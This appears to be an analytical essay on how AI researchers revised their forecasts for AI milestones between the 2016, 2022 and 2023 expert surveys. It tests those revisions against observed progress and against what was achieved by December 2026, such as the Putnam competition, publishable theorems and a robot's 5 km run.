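| Write a high-school history essay | 2023 | No | 3 |

Re-creating a scene and transcription each have two entries because Alexander's tables disagree. His table of the 2016 forecasts gives dates for both tasks, but his later tables mark them as not yet done. He says six tasks came earlier than the 2016 respondents predicted, which is right only if both of these count as done, and nine came earlier than the 2022 respondents predicted, which is right only if neither does. The counts would be six and eleven if both were treated as done throughout, or four and nine if neither was.

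Alexander and Levermore discussed their verdicts publicly in March 2023, and both changed their minds on some tasks. Levermore had counted StarCraft as done and explaining game moves as not done, but reversed both within days.

There was little evidence that AI could explain moves in games. Alexander had played part of a chess game with ChatGPT, which explained its moves well until it began making impossible ones. Levermore had it explain its moves in Scrabble, then asked it to imagine watching a program play an Atari game and describe what the program was doing. Neither of them asked ChatGPT to explain the real choices of a strong game-playing program, although the milestone covers any game that a machine plays well. However, the explanation only has to feel complete to a layman.

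The verdict on sorting is even weaker. The system must learn to sort without being given the form of the solution, and ChatGPT's training text presumably contained many descriptions of sorting algorithms. Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Impacts argued that language models should not count for this task. Levermore credited a 2020 program that uses machine learning to estimate where each number belongs in the list. Stein-Perlman deferred to him, but the program's designers wrote the sorting procedure that uses those estimates. Sorting does not belong in the control group, because AI met the milestone before the 2022 survey if this program qualifies and may not have met it even after ChatGPT if it doesn't.

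Stein-Perlman raised a similar objection to the Python task, in which the system is "given only" a specification and some examples. Codex, the model behind GitHub's Copilot, had seen plenty of sorting code in training. Levermore replied that "given" refers to the request, not the training data. Levermore's reading seems more natural, because other task descriptions mention training explicitly when they restrict it.

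When AI became able to write the history essay depends on which chatbot one tests. Levermore rejected ChatGPT partly because a teacher had given two of its essays 9 out of 20 or less. Alexander thought that Microsoft's Bing chatbot, released in February 2023, was good enough, which presumably explains his date. Yet he opens his article by saying that AI started writing high-school essays "last year", meaning 2022. If 2022 is right, the essay would be another task for the control group.

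There may also be finished tasks that neither list includes. Alexander at first thought ChatGPT could translate as well as an untrained bilingual, but three people Levermore asked all believed they translated better. In 2020, DeepMind's Agent57 beat the standard human scores on all 57 games of the usual Atari benchmark. Neither author counts beating professional testers at Atari as done, perhaps because the task covers *all* Atari games. Respondents in 2022 expected it to take another five years.

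Levermore counted only what labs had publicly achieved, a stricter test than feasibility, and he acknowledges that his total is probably too low. In a note on *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, he also declined to revise his verdicts in light of GPT-4 because that would have violated his criteria.

These disputes make the exact count unreliable, but the main finding still holds. Without sorting and game moves, the control group still has three question-answering tasks, which respondents predicted were 4.5, 5 and 10 years away.

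### The same tasks in 2023

By October 2023, ChatGPT had been public for more than ten months and, if Alexander's verdicts are right, AI had already done all nine tasks on his list. Respondents still put them in the future. The table gives a rough wait for each task among people who named years, calculated by subtracting the fall that Grace and colleagues reported from Alexander's 2022 median. The last column comes from the averaged curves.

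| Task | Years ahead in 2022 | Rough years ahead in 2023 | 50% year in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write simple Python code | 3 | 0.5 | by 2028 |
| Write a high-school history essay | 3 | 1.8 | by 2028 |
| Answer open-ended factual questions | 5 | 2.8 | by 2028 |
| Group images of unfamiliar objects | 3 | 2.8 | by 2028 |
| Answer simple factual questions | 4.5 | 2.9 | by 2028 |
| Win the World Series of Poker | 5 | 4.0 | by 2028 |
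| Learn to sort long lists | 5 | 4.2 | by 2030 |
| Answer questions with no settled answer | 10 | 5.0 | by 2028 |
| Explain a machine's game moves | 9 | 7.2 | 2030–2033 |

The rough waits are probably a little too short, because they mix medians with trimmed means. The figure for Python is the least reliable, since the fall in its forecast has a margin of error of about three years either way. Even so, Python had the earliest forecast date of all 39 tasks, and many respondents may by then have considered it done. Respondents still expected poker to take about four more years, although Pluribus had come out four years earlier.

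### Why the dates were so late

The team's method of combining answers can't explain the 2022 dates, because Alexander's medians come directly from the answers of people who gave a number of years, and they could have answered zero.

The fixed-years framing could have delayed the combined dates for 2023, because respondents had no way to distinguish a finished task from one they were sure would be feasible within ten years. Zhang and colleagues reduced this problem in 2019 by also asking about one and five years ahead. The fitted curve's floor at zero matters less. If everyone who thought a task was unfinished had an exponential curve that reached 50% at five years, a combined date three years ahead would mean that only about a quarter of respondents thought the task was finished.

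Some respondents may have read the task descriptions more strictly than the judges did. To pass the two tasks on easily googled questions, AI has to answer *any* such question "better than an expert" who has internet access, using answers it found on the internet. ChatGPT had no web access when it was released and sometimes made up facts, so a careful reader could reasonably have said that it failed.

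But the dates don't follow the strictness of the descriptions. For questions with no settled answer, the description only requires "good answers" and doesn't mention experts. Respondents still put that task 10 years ahead in 2022, about twice as far as the two with the expert standard, and it was still further away in 2023. They seem to have reacted to how hard the task sounded. Grace and colleagues estimate that the whole 2023 survey took a median of 16 minutes, which left little time for weighing conditions. The poker description also sets almost no conditions.

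Respondents' doubts about what the question meant are harder to rule out as an explanation. Asking how many years until a task is feasible implies that it isn't feasible yet, and some task descriptions reinforce this. For example, the sorting description includes the remark that an early neural network design "could not do this". A respondent who knew about Pluribus might have concluded that the intended task was something harder.

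According to Alexander, a few respondents answered zero, so some were willing to say that AI could already do a task. He doesn't say how many or for which tasks. In 2022, an average of at most about 46 people per task gave a number of years, and the median would have been zero only if about half of them had answered zero.

The most likely explanation for the poker forecasts is that many respondents didn't know about Pluribus or didn't think of it. The survey assigned tasks at random, so a specialist in medical imaging could be asked about card games. The median predicted wait for poker grew between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, so Pluribus's 2019 result had no visible effect on the forecasts.

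By contrast, researchers in every subfield heard about ChatGPT. Among these nine tasks, the wait fell significantly between 2022 and 2023 only for open-ended questions and questions with no settled answer. It fell by about a year or less for poker, sorting, and grouping images. We would expect this if respondents mostly updated on news they had personally come across. The fit isn't perfect, because the falls for simple factual questions and the history essay were not significant either, although those tasks had shorter waits to begin with.

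In 2023, however, people who had published at the two original conferences gave nearly the same dates for all nine tasks as those who had not, although the added venues brought in a wider range of specialties. This is a crude test of whether specialists knew more, because each venue covers many subfields.

A better test is possible because the survey asked some respondents which area of AI they had worked in longest, and Grace and colleagues have published the anonymized answers. If researchers who work on games mostly answered zero years for poker while everyone else said five, unfamiliarity would be the main cause. If the games researchers also said five, they were probably doubting the question or reading it strictly.

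## Were the largest revisions where progress had been seen?

The largest revisions matched visible progress only roughly. After ChatGPT's release, researchers moved their dates earlier for most tasks involving language, speech, music or code, and kept the same dates or moved them later for most games and robot tasks. But revisions were not consistently larger in areas with striking advances than in areas with modest ones, and a few distant dates moved earlier without any relevant advance.

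### Rating the progress

To answer this question, we need ratings of progress that do not depend on the forecasts. Anyone rating progress now already knows how the forecasts changed and could unintentionally choose ratings that match. We therefore give each group of tasks a single rating, so that we cannot adjust one task's rating to fit its revision. We count only what labs released or published between August 2022 and October 2023.

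A group's progress is "large" if those months brought a leap that most machine learning researchers would have noticed, "some" if the advances were narrower, and "little" if there was nothing comparable. If researchers responded to the progress they saw, forecast dates should have moved earlier the most in groups with large progress and the least in groups with little. A random or reversed order would count against the idea.

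| Group | What appeared between the surveys | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions (3 question tasks, phone banking, explaining game moves) | ChatGPT; Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which searched the web; GPT-4, which scored 86% on MMLU, a test of 57 subjects, against 70% for its predecessor GPT-3.5 | Large |
| Writing (history essay, bestseller) | ChatGPT; GPT-4, which got the top grade on the Advanced Placement exam in US history, partly an essay exam | Large |
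| Code (Python, sorting) | GPT-4 solved 67% of the short Python problems in the HumanEval test, against 48% for GPT-3.5 | Large |
| Speech (transcribing, reading aloud) | OpenAI's speech recognizer Whisper; Microsoft's VALL-E, which copied a voice from a three-second recording | Large |
| Translation (3 tasks) | Meta's SeamlessM4T, which translated speech and text in nearly 100 languages | Some |
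| Music (2 tasks) | Google's MusicLM, which made music from a written description; "Heart on My Sleeve", a song with cloned voices of Drake and The Weeknd | Some |
| Vision (3 tasks) | Meta's Segment Anything, which outlined objects in pictures; Gaussian splatting, a fast way to re-create filmed scenes | Some |
| Mathematics (Putnam, theorems) | The best score on MATH, a set of school competition problems, rose from 50% to 84% | Some |
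| Games (7 tasks) | The main results were in Diplomacy and Minecraft, which the survey did not ask about | Little |
| Robotics (3 tasks) | Google DeepMind's RT-2, which let a robot arm follow a wider range of instructions | Little |
| Science (equations of a virtual world) | No widely noticed result | Little |

Explaining a machine's game moves is in the first group because it requires language rather than skill at the game.

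The ratings for writing and games are debatable, and "some" would also be fair for both. Chatbots wrote fluent stories, but the science fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* stopped taking submissions in February 2023 because of the number of these stories, not their quality. In games, a Google DeepMind team published BBF in May 2023, a program that matched human scores on a set of Atari games after two hours of play.

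The findings that Grace and colleagues cite from the 2024 AI Index, an annual Stanford report, don't provide a more neutral set of progress ratings, because they describe how good AI was, not how much it had improved. The report found that AI had passed human scores on several tests of image classification, visual reasoning and English, but not on competition mathematics or planning. Image classifiers had already matched the usual human benchmark by 2015, while mathematics was still below the human level but improving fast.

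### The result

The table compares the ratings with the average revision in each group. As before, the figures come from people who named years, and a minus sign means an earlier date. The last column shows the average fall in the wait as a share of the average wait in 2022.

| Group | Progress | Average change in date (years) | Fall in the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | Large | −2.4 | 56% |
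| Answering questions | Large | −1.1 | 35% |
| Speech | Large | −1.1 | 47% |
| Code | Large | −0.4 | 42% |
| Translation | Some | −1.4 | 38% |
| Music | Some | −1.3 | 42% |
| Mathematics | Some | −0.2 | 14% |
| Vision | Some | +0.1 | 26% |
| Robotics | Little | 0.0 | 19% |
| Games | Little | +0.4 | 15% |
| Science | Little | +4.8 | wait grew by 71% |

A rank correlation measures how well two orderings agree, from 1 for perfect agreement through 0 for none to −1 for complete reversal. The ratings have a rank correlation of 0.68 with the changes in date and 0.80 with the percentage falls. At least with these ratings, larger revisions tended to come where more progress had been seen.

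The first figure falls to 0.59 if games get a rating of "some", to 0.54 if writing does, and to 0.42 if both do. With only 11 groups, a correlation of 0.42 could easily arise by chance. Leaving out the science task, whose date moved in opposite directions on the two measures, lowers the original figure to 0.58.

The correlation is 0.43 when all 32 tasks are treated separately and each is given its group's rating. It is 0.49 using the ranking by averaged curves, which covers both forms of the question but leaves out the theorem task. These figures are lower because a single task's revision is much noisier than a group's average.

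Almost all of the agreement comes from the difference between tasks with little progress and the rest. In the ranking by averaged curves, tasks with large progress rank 12th on average, those with some progress 13th, and those with little progress 22nd or 23rd. Merging "large" and "some" into a single rating raises the correlation slightly, from 0.49 to 0.54. Researchers' revisions thus reflected whether an area had advanced, but we can't tell from these data whether they also reflected how much it had advanced.

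The contrast is probably real. Seven of the eight lowest tasks in that ranking are games or robot tasks, and the eighth is sorting. Among people who named years, the predicted wait fell by an average of 2.2 years for the 21 tasks with large or some progress and by 1.0 year for the ten games and robot tasks. The standard error of the difference is about 0.55 years, so a gap this large would occur by chance about one time in 40.

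### A second set of ratings

Before the third survey, Alexander published his verdicts on which tasks AI had done, so the 2023 forecasts can't have influenced them. He judged that AI first did six tasks in the second half of 2022 or in 2023: the five he credited to ChatGPT and the history essay.

The dates for these six tasks moved 0.9 years earlier on average, compared with 0.3 years for the other 26. This is the expected direction, but one task, answering questions that have no settled answer, accounts for the whole difference. The other five also moved 0.3 years earlier on average.

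This is a stricter test than the first, because AI can get much closer to doing a task without being able to do it. A researcher impressed by GPT-4's prose might have predicted an AI-written bestseller sooner without thinking that GPT-4 could write one. Some of Alexander's six tasks may also not have been achieved, given the disputes over sorting and explaining game moves. Still, the ratings least likely to be affected by hindsight give the weaker result.

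### Tasks that do not fit

The clearest mismatch between revision and progress is the 5 km race for two-legged robots. Its forecast date moved 2.3 years earlier, the third-largest change among people who named years. The best-known running result of the period was a 100-meter record for two-legged robots, which Oregon State University announced in September 2022. Its robot Cassie finished in 24.73 seconds, averaging about 4 meters per second. The fastest human runners average about 6.5 meters per second over 5 km. A robot that could not reach that speed in a sprint was far from holding it for nearly 13 minutes on city streets, so the record was no reason to expect the milestone soon.

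Some of the revision may be due to chance, since its margin of error includes zero. But the task also ranks eighth by averaged curves, well above every other robot task.

By contrast, the forecast date for the history essay barely moved, even though ChatGPT demonstrated this task more directly than any other on the list.

One possible reason is that the description requires the essay to "receive high grades and pass plagiarism detectors". In the summer of 2022, "plagiarism detectors" would have meant software that looks for copied passages. By October 2023, several companies were selling detectors for AI-written text, and Turnitin, whose plagiarism checker many schools use, had added one in April. Respondents who had these in mind were forecasting a harder task than the 2022 respondents, even though the wording was the same. This is only a guess, because nobody asked respondents how they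 read the description.

The forecasts for occupations also fit poorly with the idea that the largest revisions were where progress had been seen. The predicted date for automating the job of AI researcher moved about 21 years earlier among people who named years. GPT-4 was better at programming than earlier models, but no system in 2023 could carry out a research project by itself. The date for retail salespeople moved 2.2 years earlier, although much of their work is physical and robots had barely improved.

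### Three rival explanations

Other things changed between the surveys besides the technology, and the tasks differed in more than how much AI had advanced. Three explanations could produce some of the same pattern:

- Researchers may have become more optimistic about AI in general. In that case, dates should have moved earlier in every area, including those without progress.
- Distant dates have more room to move. In that case, the size of a revision should depend on how far away the task was in 2022 and not on its area.
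- Near dates have little room to move earlier. In that case, the nearest tasks should have small revisions even where progress was large.

The next table groups the tasks by how far in the future the 2022 forecasts placed them and by whether their area had advanced. It leaves out the virtual-world task.

| Wait in 2022 | Large or some progress | Little progress |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 5 years | 0.1 years earlier (4 tasks) | 1.4 years later (2 tasks) |
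| Exactly 5 years | 0.8 years earlier (10 tasks) | 0.8 years later (5 tasks) |
| 6 to 15 years | 1.7 years earlier (7 tasks) | 1.2 years earlier (3 tasks) |

The middle row is the best evidence that progress mattered. The median wait in 2022 was the same for all 15 tasks, so the forecasts could rise or fall by about the same amount. Ten of the tasks were in areas that had advanced, and five were in areas that had not. If we pair each of the ten with each of the five, the wait fell further for the task whose area had advanced in 46 of the 50 pairs. General optimism can't explain this difference, and neither can how far each forecast was able to move.

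How far away a task was forecast to be also mattered, as reading down either column shows. In 2022, the three tasks in the bottom right cell (Go with limited training, playing an unfamiliar game and the 5 km race) were all forecast to be 10 years away, and all three dates then moved earlier. The change in the race's date therefore looks more like part of a general shift in distant dates than a response to news about robots.

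#### General optimism

Distant dates can move earlier by more years than near ones, so general optimism would explain this shift. It would also explain the much larger revision for high-level machine intelligence, which no single advance prompted.

The rest of the survey contains only mixed signs of such a change in mood. Grace and colleagues asked respondents whether progress in their own area had been faster in the first or the second half of their time working in it. The share who chose the second half rose slightly, from 56% in 2022 to 60% in 2023, but was still below the 67% of 2016.

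The public letters about AI safety do not seem to have alarmed the researchers either. The average probability they gave to an extremely bad outcome from human-level AI, such as human extinction, fell from 14% to 9%. Their mood about the speed of AI may still have changed, but this drop makes the letters a less likely cause.

Respondents could also have had a good reason to move the date for the race without any news about robots. Someone who now expects AI to take over AI research sooner should expect faster progress on everything that comes afterward, including robots that can run. The faster progress would come too late to affect a task two or five years away, but it could affect one ten years away.

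Neither account easily explains the forecasts for two other distant milestones. Respondents put publishable theorems 15 years away in 2022 and truck driving about 12 years away in 2023, but neither date moved earlier among those who named years. The estimate for theorems is weak evidence because its margin of error is about seven years either way, but the estimate for truck driving is more precise.

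#### Salespeople and truck drivers

Truck drivers and retail salespeople are particularly useful to compare because each respondent who was asked about occupations gave dates for both, and the two jobs were forecast to become replaceable at broadly similar distances in the future. The expected wait until salespeople could be replaced fell by 3.5 years, while the wait for truck drivers rose slightly. The 2016 forecast had truck drivers becoming replaceable four years before salespeople, but by 2023 salespeople came first.

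Chatbots could now hold a conversation with a customer, while self-driving vehicles had suffered setbacks. Argo AI, a company backed by Ford and Volkswagen, shut down in October 2022, and Waymo put its trucking program aside in July 2023. This contrast makes the retail revision look more like a response to progress than it does by itself, although chatbots can't do physical parts of the job such as restocking shelves.

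If the two results are independent, a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in 30. But opinions about these jobs vary widely. Adamczewski shows that the middle half of answers in 2023 put the chance that machines could replace salespeople within 20 years at between 30% and 90%.

#### Too little room

The history essay's forecast date was already too near in 2022 for it to have had one of the largest revisions. The forecast wait was 3 years, so the date could have moved earlier by at most 1.75 years. That limit does not explain why the date did not move earlier at all.

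Python, StarCraft and grouping images also had a median wait of 3 years in 2022. In the 2023 survey, the wait was 2.5 years shorter for Python, 0.2 years shorter for grouping images and almost half a year longer for StarCraft. All four tasks were equally close to the floor in 2022, so the floor can't be the reason for the differences between them.

The passage of time explains the later dates for StarCraft and Angry Birds better than a shortage of room to move earlier, which cannot make a date move later. These two dates moved 1.4 years later on average, close to the 1.25 years between the surveys. We would expect this from forecasters who thought the chance of success was the same each year and had heard nothing relevant about either game.

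The comparisons suggest that progress in an area made a difference of roughly a year and a half for tasks up to five years away, but only about half a year for more distant tasks. Dates for the more distant tasks moved earlier whether or not there had been progress in the area. But the bottom row has only ten tasks, and without the theorem task the difference there would be about a year.

### The same check for 2016 to 2022

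The idea fits the revisions between 2016 and 2022 much less well. In those six years, AI advanced greatly in language, code, speech, translation, vision and games, and less in mathematics and music. Robots also improved less. The robot Cassie took 53 minutes to complete its first 5 km run in 2021. If researchers had revised their forecasts to reflect this progress, the dates for games and language tasks should have slipped less than the dates for robots.

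The largest revisions were not concentrated where progress had been seen. By Alexander's medians, the average forecast date moved 5.4 years later for games, 4.5 for answering questions and 4.2 for robotics. Across the 11 groups, the rank correlation between progress and revisions is about −0.1, so the two were almost unrelated.

The forecasts for games are especially hard to reconcile with the idea. AI beat top professionals at poker and reached the highest league in StarCraft II, but it did not overtake the best human players at Angry Birds. Yet the forecast date moved later by eight years for poker, five for StarCraft, and only four for Angry Birds.

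Comparing tasks that were equally far away in 2016 does not support the idea either. Among those forecast to be exactly 10 years away, the two games and two robot tasks slipped by an average of 3.5 years, and the three tasks that involve answering questions or explaining moves by four.

The three dates that moved much earlier in this period fit the pattern better. The early language models that Zhang and colleagues point to may explain the change for writing a bestseller. Google's Minerva model reached its 50% score on MATH in June 2022, while the second survey was open, but the Putnam date had probably moved well before that. Distant dates had more room to move in this period too.

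The contrast between the two periods has at least two plausible causes. Six years without success is a good reason to push back forecasts that a task would be done soon, and those delays may have hidden any differences between areas. Respondents also seem to react mainly to news that reaches them, as their forecasts for tasks AI had already done suggested, and far more of them had probably come across ChatGPT than any poker program.

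## Did researchers correct too little or too much?

Researchers changed their dates for mathematics far too little in 2023. They put the Putnam competition at least six years away and publishable theorems 22 years away. AI outscored the best Putnam entrants about two years later, and by late 2026 it was settling famous open problems. The date for two-legged running was also too late. There is no sign that the dates for video games and household robots were too late, and the date for Angry Birds has probably passed without a public success.

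### What a rational revision looks like

A revision can turn out too small and still have been reasonable, because forecasters have only the evidence available at the time. Economists therefore look for patterns that forecasters could have noticed and corrected.

William Nordhaus set out the basic idea in *Forecasting Efficiency* (1987). If you can tell which way your forecast of a fixed event will move next year, you should move it now. Let π_t be the probability, at time *t*, that a task will be feasible by some fixed calendar date. Then a rational forecaster has

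π_t = E_t[π_{t+1}]

where E_t is the average over everything that might happen next, given what the forecaster knows at time *t*.

Suppose that in 2022 someone gives a task a 50% chance of being feasible by 2027, with the same chance of success each year. There is a 13% chance that AI can do it within a year, in which case their probability rises to 100%. Otherwise it falls to 43%, because only four years are left. The average of the two, weighted by how likely they are, is again 50%. Their probability will change, but they can't know in advance whether it will rise or fall.

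This rule applies to the probability for a fixed date, not to the 50% year. While a task remains unfinished, its 50% year should usually move later, so repeatedly pushing it back can be rational.

Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin added a test of size in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (2021). They showed that a rational forecaster's squared changes, added up until the outcome is known, should on average equal the uncertainty at the start:

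E[(π₁ − π₀)² + (π₂ − π₁)² + …] = π₀(1 − π₀)

Someone whose probabilities swing back and forth will exceed this total, which is a sign of overreaction.

The 13-year revision for human-level AI (HLMI) looks smaller by this measure. A gamma curve through the 10% and 50% dates from 2022 gives about a 36% chance of HLMI by 2047, compared with 50% in 2023. The squared change is 0.02, less than a tenth of the starting uncertainty of 0.23. A rational forecaster could easily make a revision that large in a year with a lot of news. But a single revision isn't enough for the test, which needs many revisions of the same forecast.

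### Comparing revisions with later errors

Olivier Coibion and Yuriy Gorodnichenko proposed a regression that needs fewer revisions, in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process* (2015). Adapted to the surveys, it is

A − F₂₀₂₃ = α + β(F₂₀₂₃ − F₂₀₂₂) + ε

where A is the year a task became feasible, F is the forecast year from each survey, α is a constant error shared by all tasks, and ε is chance. The left side is the forecast error and the bracket is the revision.

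A positive β means that errors tend to run in the same direction as the last revision, so forecasters undercorrected, and a negative β means they overcorrected. For example, suppose researchers moved a date from 2032 to 2030 and the task became feasible in 2028. They moved the date two years earlier, and the remaining error was another two years in the same direction. If this happened consistently and α were zero, β would be 1, and researchers would have moved their dates half as far as they should have. Coibion and Gorodnichenko found a β of about 1.2 for professional forecasts of US inflation.

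A group can have a positive β even if every member is rational. If people react correctly to the news they see, but most of them miss most of it, the group's average will still move too slowly. That probably happened in these surveys, judging by the poker forecasts.

### Unfinished tasks and shared surprises

The regression needs the year in which each task became feasible. For a task that isn't yet feasible, we know only that this year is in the future, so we can put a lower bound on the error but not an upper one. If a task was forecast for 2025 and still isn't feasible in December 2026, the forecast was at least a year or two early. If it was forecast for 2030, the lower bound is about −3 years, so the forecast could turn out to be either early or late.

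Counting only finished tasks would make researchers look too pessimistic even if their forecasts were unbiased, because a task that the 2023 survey forecast for 2030 could already have arrived early but can't yet be late. A fairer check is to compare how many tasks the forecasts implied would be feasible by now with how many are.

The tasks are also not independent tests. One advance in language models can make essays, factual answers, Python code and translation feasible at nearly the same time, and a forecaster who missed that advance will be wrong about all of them. If the errors for any two tasks have a correlation of ρ, then *n* tasks have as much information about the average error as

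n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For 32 tasks and a correlation of 0.3, that is about three. Nobody knows the true correlation, but even at 0.1 the 32 tasks would be worth only about eight.

### Where the tasks stood in December 2026

The table below covers 12 of the shared tasks and one that the team added in 2023. The 2022 dates are Alexander's medians and the 2023 dates come from the averaged curves, so the difference between the columns doesn't properly measure how much the forecasts changed. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of forecasts by the careers organization 80,000 Hours, takes both dates for the Python task from the averaged curves, which give about 2027 in the 2022 survey and 2025 in the 2023 survey.

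Evidence on whether AI can now do these tasks is uneven. Mathematics has clear results, but few people check whether AI can play Angry Birds. The closest thing to an assessment of StarCraft against the survey's exact wording is from 2020, when Katja Grace wrote in *Atari early* that she thought AI was close but had not met the task as stated. AI Digest's *Timeline of AI forecasts* lists open forecasts that give an 84% chance that robots will fold laundry for consumers and a 63% chance that AI-written books will reach the *New York Times* fiction list. Neither quite matches the survey's task, because the survey doesn't require a book to actually reach the list, and a useful household robot may fold more slowly than the shop employee the survey uses as its standard.

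| Task | 2022 date | 2023 date | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write simple Python code | 2025 | 2025 | Met. Alexander dates it to 2021; 80,000 Hours says 2024 at the latest |
| Write a high-school history essay | 2025 | by 2028 | Met. Alexander dates it to 2023 |
| Match the best Putnam entrants | 2027 | 2030–2033 | Met. DeepSeek's DeepSeekMath-V2 scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 paper in November 2025; the top human score was 90 |
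| Prove publishable theorems | 2037 | 2045 | Probably met. Planned Obsolescence found a similar test ambiguous in mid-2026, before the largest results |
| Solve a long-standing open problem | not asked | 2050 | Probably met. AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 |
| Fake an artist's song | 2027 | by 2028 | Probably met. In a 2025 survey for the streaming service Deezer, 97% of listeners could not tell AI songs from human ones |
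| Compose a Top 40 song | 2029 | by 2030 | Probably met. An AI-generated song led Billboard's country download chart in November 2025 |
| Write a bestseller | 2032 | about 2030 | Unclear. AI Digest lists an actual bestseller as an open forecast |
| Win a 5 km race on two legs | 2032 | 2030–2033 | Met. A robot from the phone maker Honor ran a half-marathon in 50 minutes 26 seconds in April 2026 |
| Fold laundry | 2027 | by 2030 | Not shown at the required speed. Physical Intelligence's robots have folded mixed laundry since 2024, but slowly |
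| Assemble any LEGO set | 2027 | 2030–2033 | Not shown. The company Generalist had a robot copy small brick structures in September 2025 |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players | 2025 | by 2028 | Not shown from video of the screen. Grace thought AI was close in 2020 |
| Beat the best Angry Birds players | 2024 | by 2028 | Not shown. Alexander counted it as unmet in 2023 |

Some of these tasks may be feasible even though AI has not been shown doing them, because a leading lab might be able to do them within a year if it tried.

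Ten tasks remain after excluding Python and the essay, which AI could probably do before the 2023 survey, and the open problem, which has no earlier forecast. If each task had a constant yearly chance of becoming feasible, with its cumulative chance reaching 50% at the date forecast in the 2023 survey, about three of the ten should have become feasible by December 2026. This estimate uses rough midpoints where only a range of dates is available.

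Three tasks in mathematics and running have been achieved or probably have been, and the two music tasks probably have too. The total is therefore close to or somewhat above what the forecasts implied, but the forecasts were mostly wrong about which tasks these would be. On the same assumptions, the 2023 forecasts gave Putnam, theorems and the race an average chance of about 19% of being feasible by now, compared with about 38% for laundry, LEGO, StarCraft and Angry Birds.

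These ten tasks were chosen partly because they make interesting cases, so they can't show how well researchers forecast all 32. But moving every date earlier by the same proportion would not have fixed these ten forecasts, because the dates for mathematics needed to be much earlier and those for some games perhaps later.

#### The race

In 2023, researchers moved their forecast for the 5 km race about two years earlier, although there had been little visible progress in running robots, and the revision was still too small. Honor's robot averaged almost 7 meters per second over 21 km. At that pace it would finish 5 km in just under 12 minutes, while the fastest people take nearly 13.

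Progress was sudden. A year earlier, the winning robot in the same Beijing event had needed two hours and 40 minutes. Respondents who thought in 2023 that general AI progress would eventually help robots were right.

#### Putnam and the choice of date

Whether the Putnam forecast was a large miss depends on how the answers are combined. The averaged curve from 2023 was at least four years late. But Alexander's 2022 median, which covers only the people who named years, was 2027, a little over a year after DeepSeek's result. Because DeepSeek's system existed in November 2025, it met the survey's definition of feasible by some point in the preceding year.

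The half of the sample who gave years predicted this task fairly well, but the answers from those who gave probabilities made the combined date much later. Some of the apparent failure to correct may therefore come from how the question was asked.

### Publishable theorems

The clearest case of researchers failing to correct a forecast is their estimate of when AI will prove publishable theorems. In the 2023 survey, they still expected this to take 22 years.

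If the chance of success were the same each year, a forecast of a 50% chance within 22 years would imply about a 9% chance by late 2026. If the yearly chance instead started low and rose, as in a gamma distribution with shape 2, the figure would be only about 2%. What happened was therefore quite unlikely under the forecast, though not ruled out.

Grace and colleagues asked for a system that proves such theorems routinely and autonomously, "including generating the theorems to prove". An AI that proves one famous conjecture doesn't meet this standard, because a mathematician proposed the conjecture and a single proof doesn't show that the AI can prove such theorems routinely.

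Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) shows how much these details matter. In mid-January 2026 its author, who forecasts AI progress, predicted that AI would not be able to get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. By the summer, AI had proved dozens of theorems. On a closer look, the author found that this did not refute the prediction as clearly as it had seemed to.

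It became less ambiguous in the following months. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), the LessWrong user djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results. Results of that importance are publishable in top journals, and there are enough of them that "routinely" is hard to deny. Some doubt remains about generating the theorems, but inventing a publishable statement is probably easier than proving one that mathematicians have failed to prove for decades, and the survey allows a lab a year to build the system. I would therefore count the task as met, some 19 years before the forecast date.

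#### Could respondents have known?

Researchers had some evidence in 2023 because AI's scores on MATH, a set of school competition problems, had recently jumped. Those who took this as a sign of general mathematical ability should have moved their forecast dates for both the theorem task and the Putnam competition.

The case for leaving the date unchanged is that competition problems have known answers and take hours at most, while research problems can take years and have no known answers. In 2023 language models still made elementary mistakes in long arguments. Nobody had shown that training on problems with checkable answers would make them better at research.

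The January 2026 prediction supports this defense. Someone who followed AI closely and had seen more than two further years of progress still expected AI to fall short of top journals for another year. Much of the decisive evidence therefore arrived in 2026. Researchers in 2023 corrected far too little given the outcome, but their error was smaller given what they could have known. It would have been sensible to revise their forecast by a few years, but a 19-year revision would have required unusual foresight.

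### The Millennium problems

According to Grace and colleagues, researchers surveyed in 2023 forecast that solving a long-standing open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, was 27 years away, further than any other task on the list. The Riemann hypothesis, one of those seven, was solved in November 2026, three years after the survey.

This task has no 2022 forecast, so there is no revision to test, but its 2023 forecast is a useful check on the theorem forecast. Both were wrong in the same direction and by a similar proportion, so the theorem error wasn't an accident of one small sample. The errors are hardly independent, though, because the same advances produced both results.

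To meet the milestone, a machine must solve a problem from a given list "without more input from humans". A proof found with AI would not qualify if mathematicians suggested the approach, broke the problem into steps or repaired gaps along the way. People or software could still check the finished proof, since that doesn't help to find it.

The Riemann proof alone therefore doesn't settle whether the milestone has been met, but it probably has been. The task needs only one success, and the problem doesn't have to be a Millennium problem. So many well-known problems were solved in a few months that people are unlikely to have supplied essential ideas for all of them. It is even less likely that no leading lab could remove the remaining human help within a year.

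### Angry Birds

Angry Birds is the opposite case. The 2016 respondents expected AI to beat the best players in 2020, and the 2022 respondents expected it in 2024. In 2023 the task had the third-earliest expected date of all 39 tasks. Respondents who named years expected it in about two years, or around the end of 2025. There appears to be no public demonstration so far.

If the task is still out of reach, researchers were too optimistic in all three surveys. They moved the date later each time, but not far enough, so this too would be undercorrection.

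Little that happened supported the forecasts. An annual Angry Birds contest tests AI programs on new levels, and in April 2020 Grace noted that the date forecast in the 2016 survey was about to pass without success. She also noticed that the contest's website cited the survey as a reason to do better, so the forecast may have encouraged some work on the task.

Angry Birds isn't necessarily harder for AI than the Riemann hypothesis. The Angry Birds contest attracts small academic teams, and a leading lab has little reason to enter. Researchers clearly overestimated how soon someone would publicly do the task, but the survey question was about when it would become feasible, and it may have been feasible for years.

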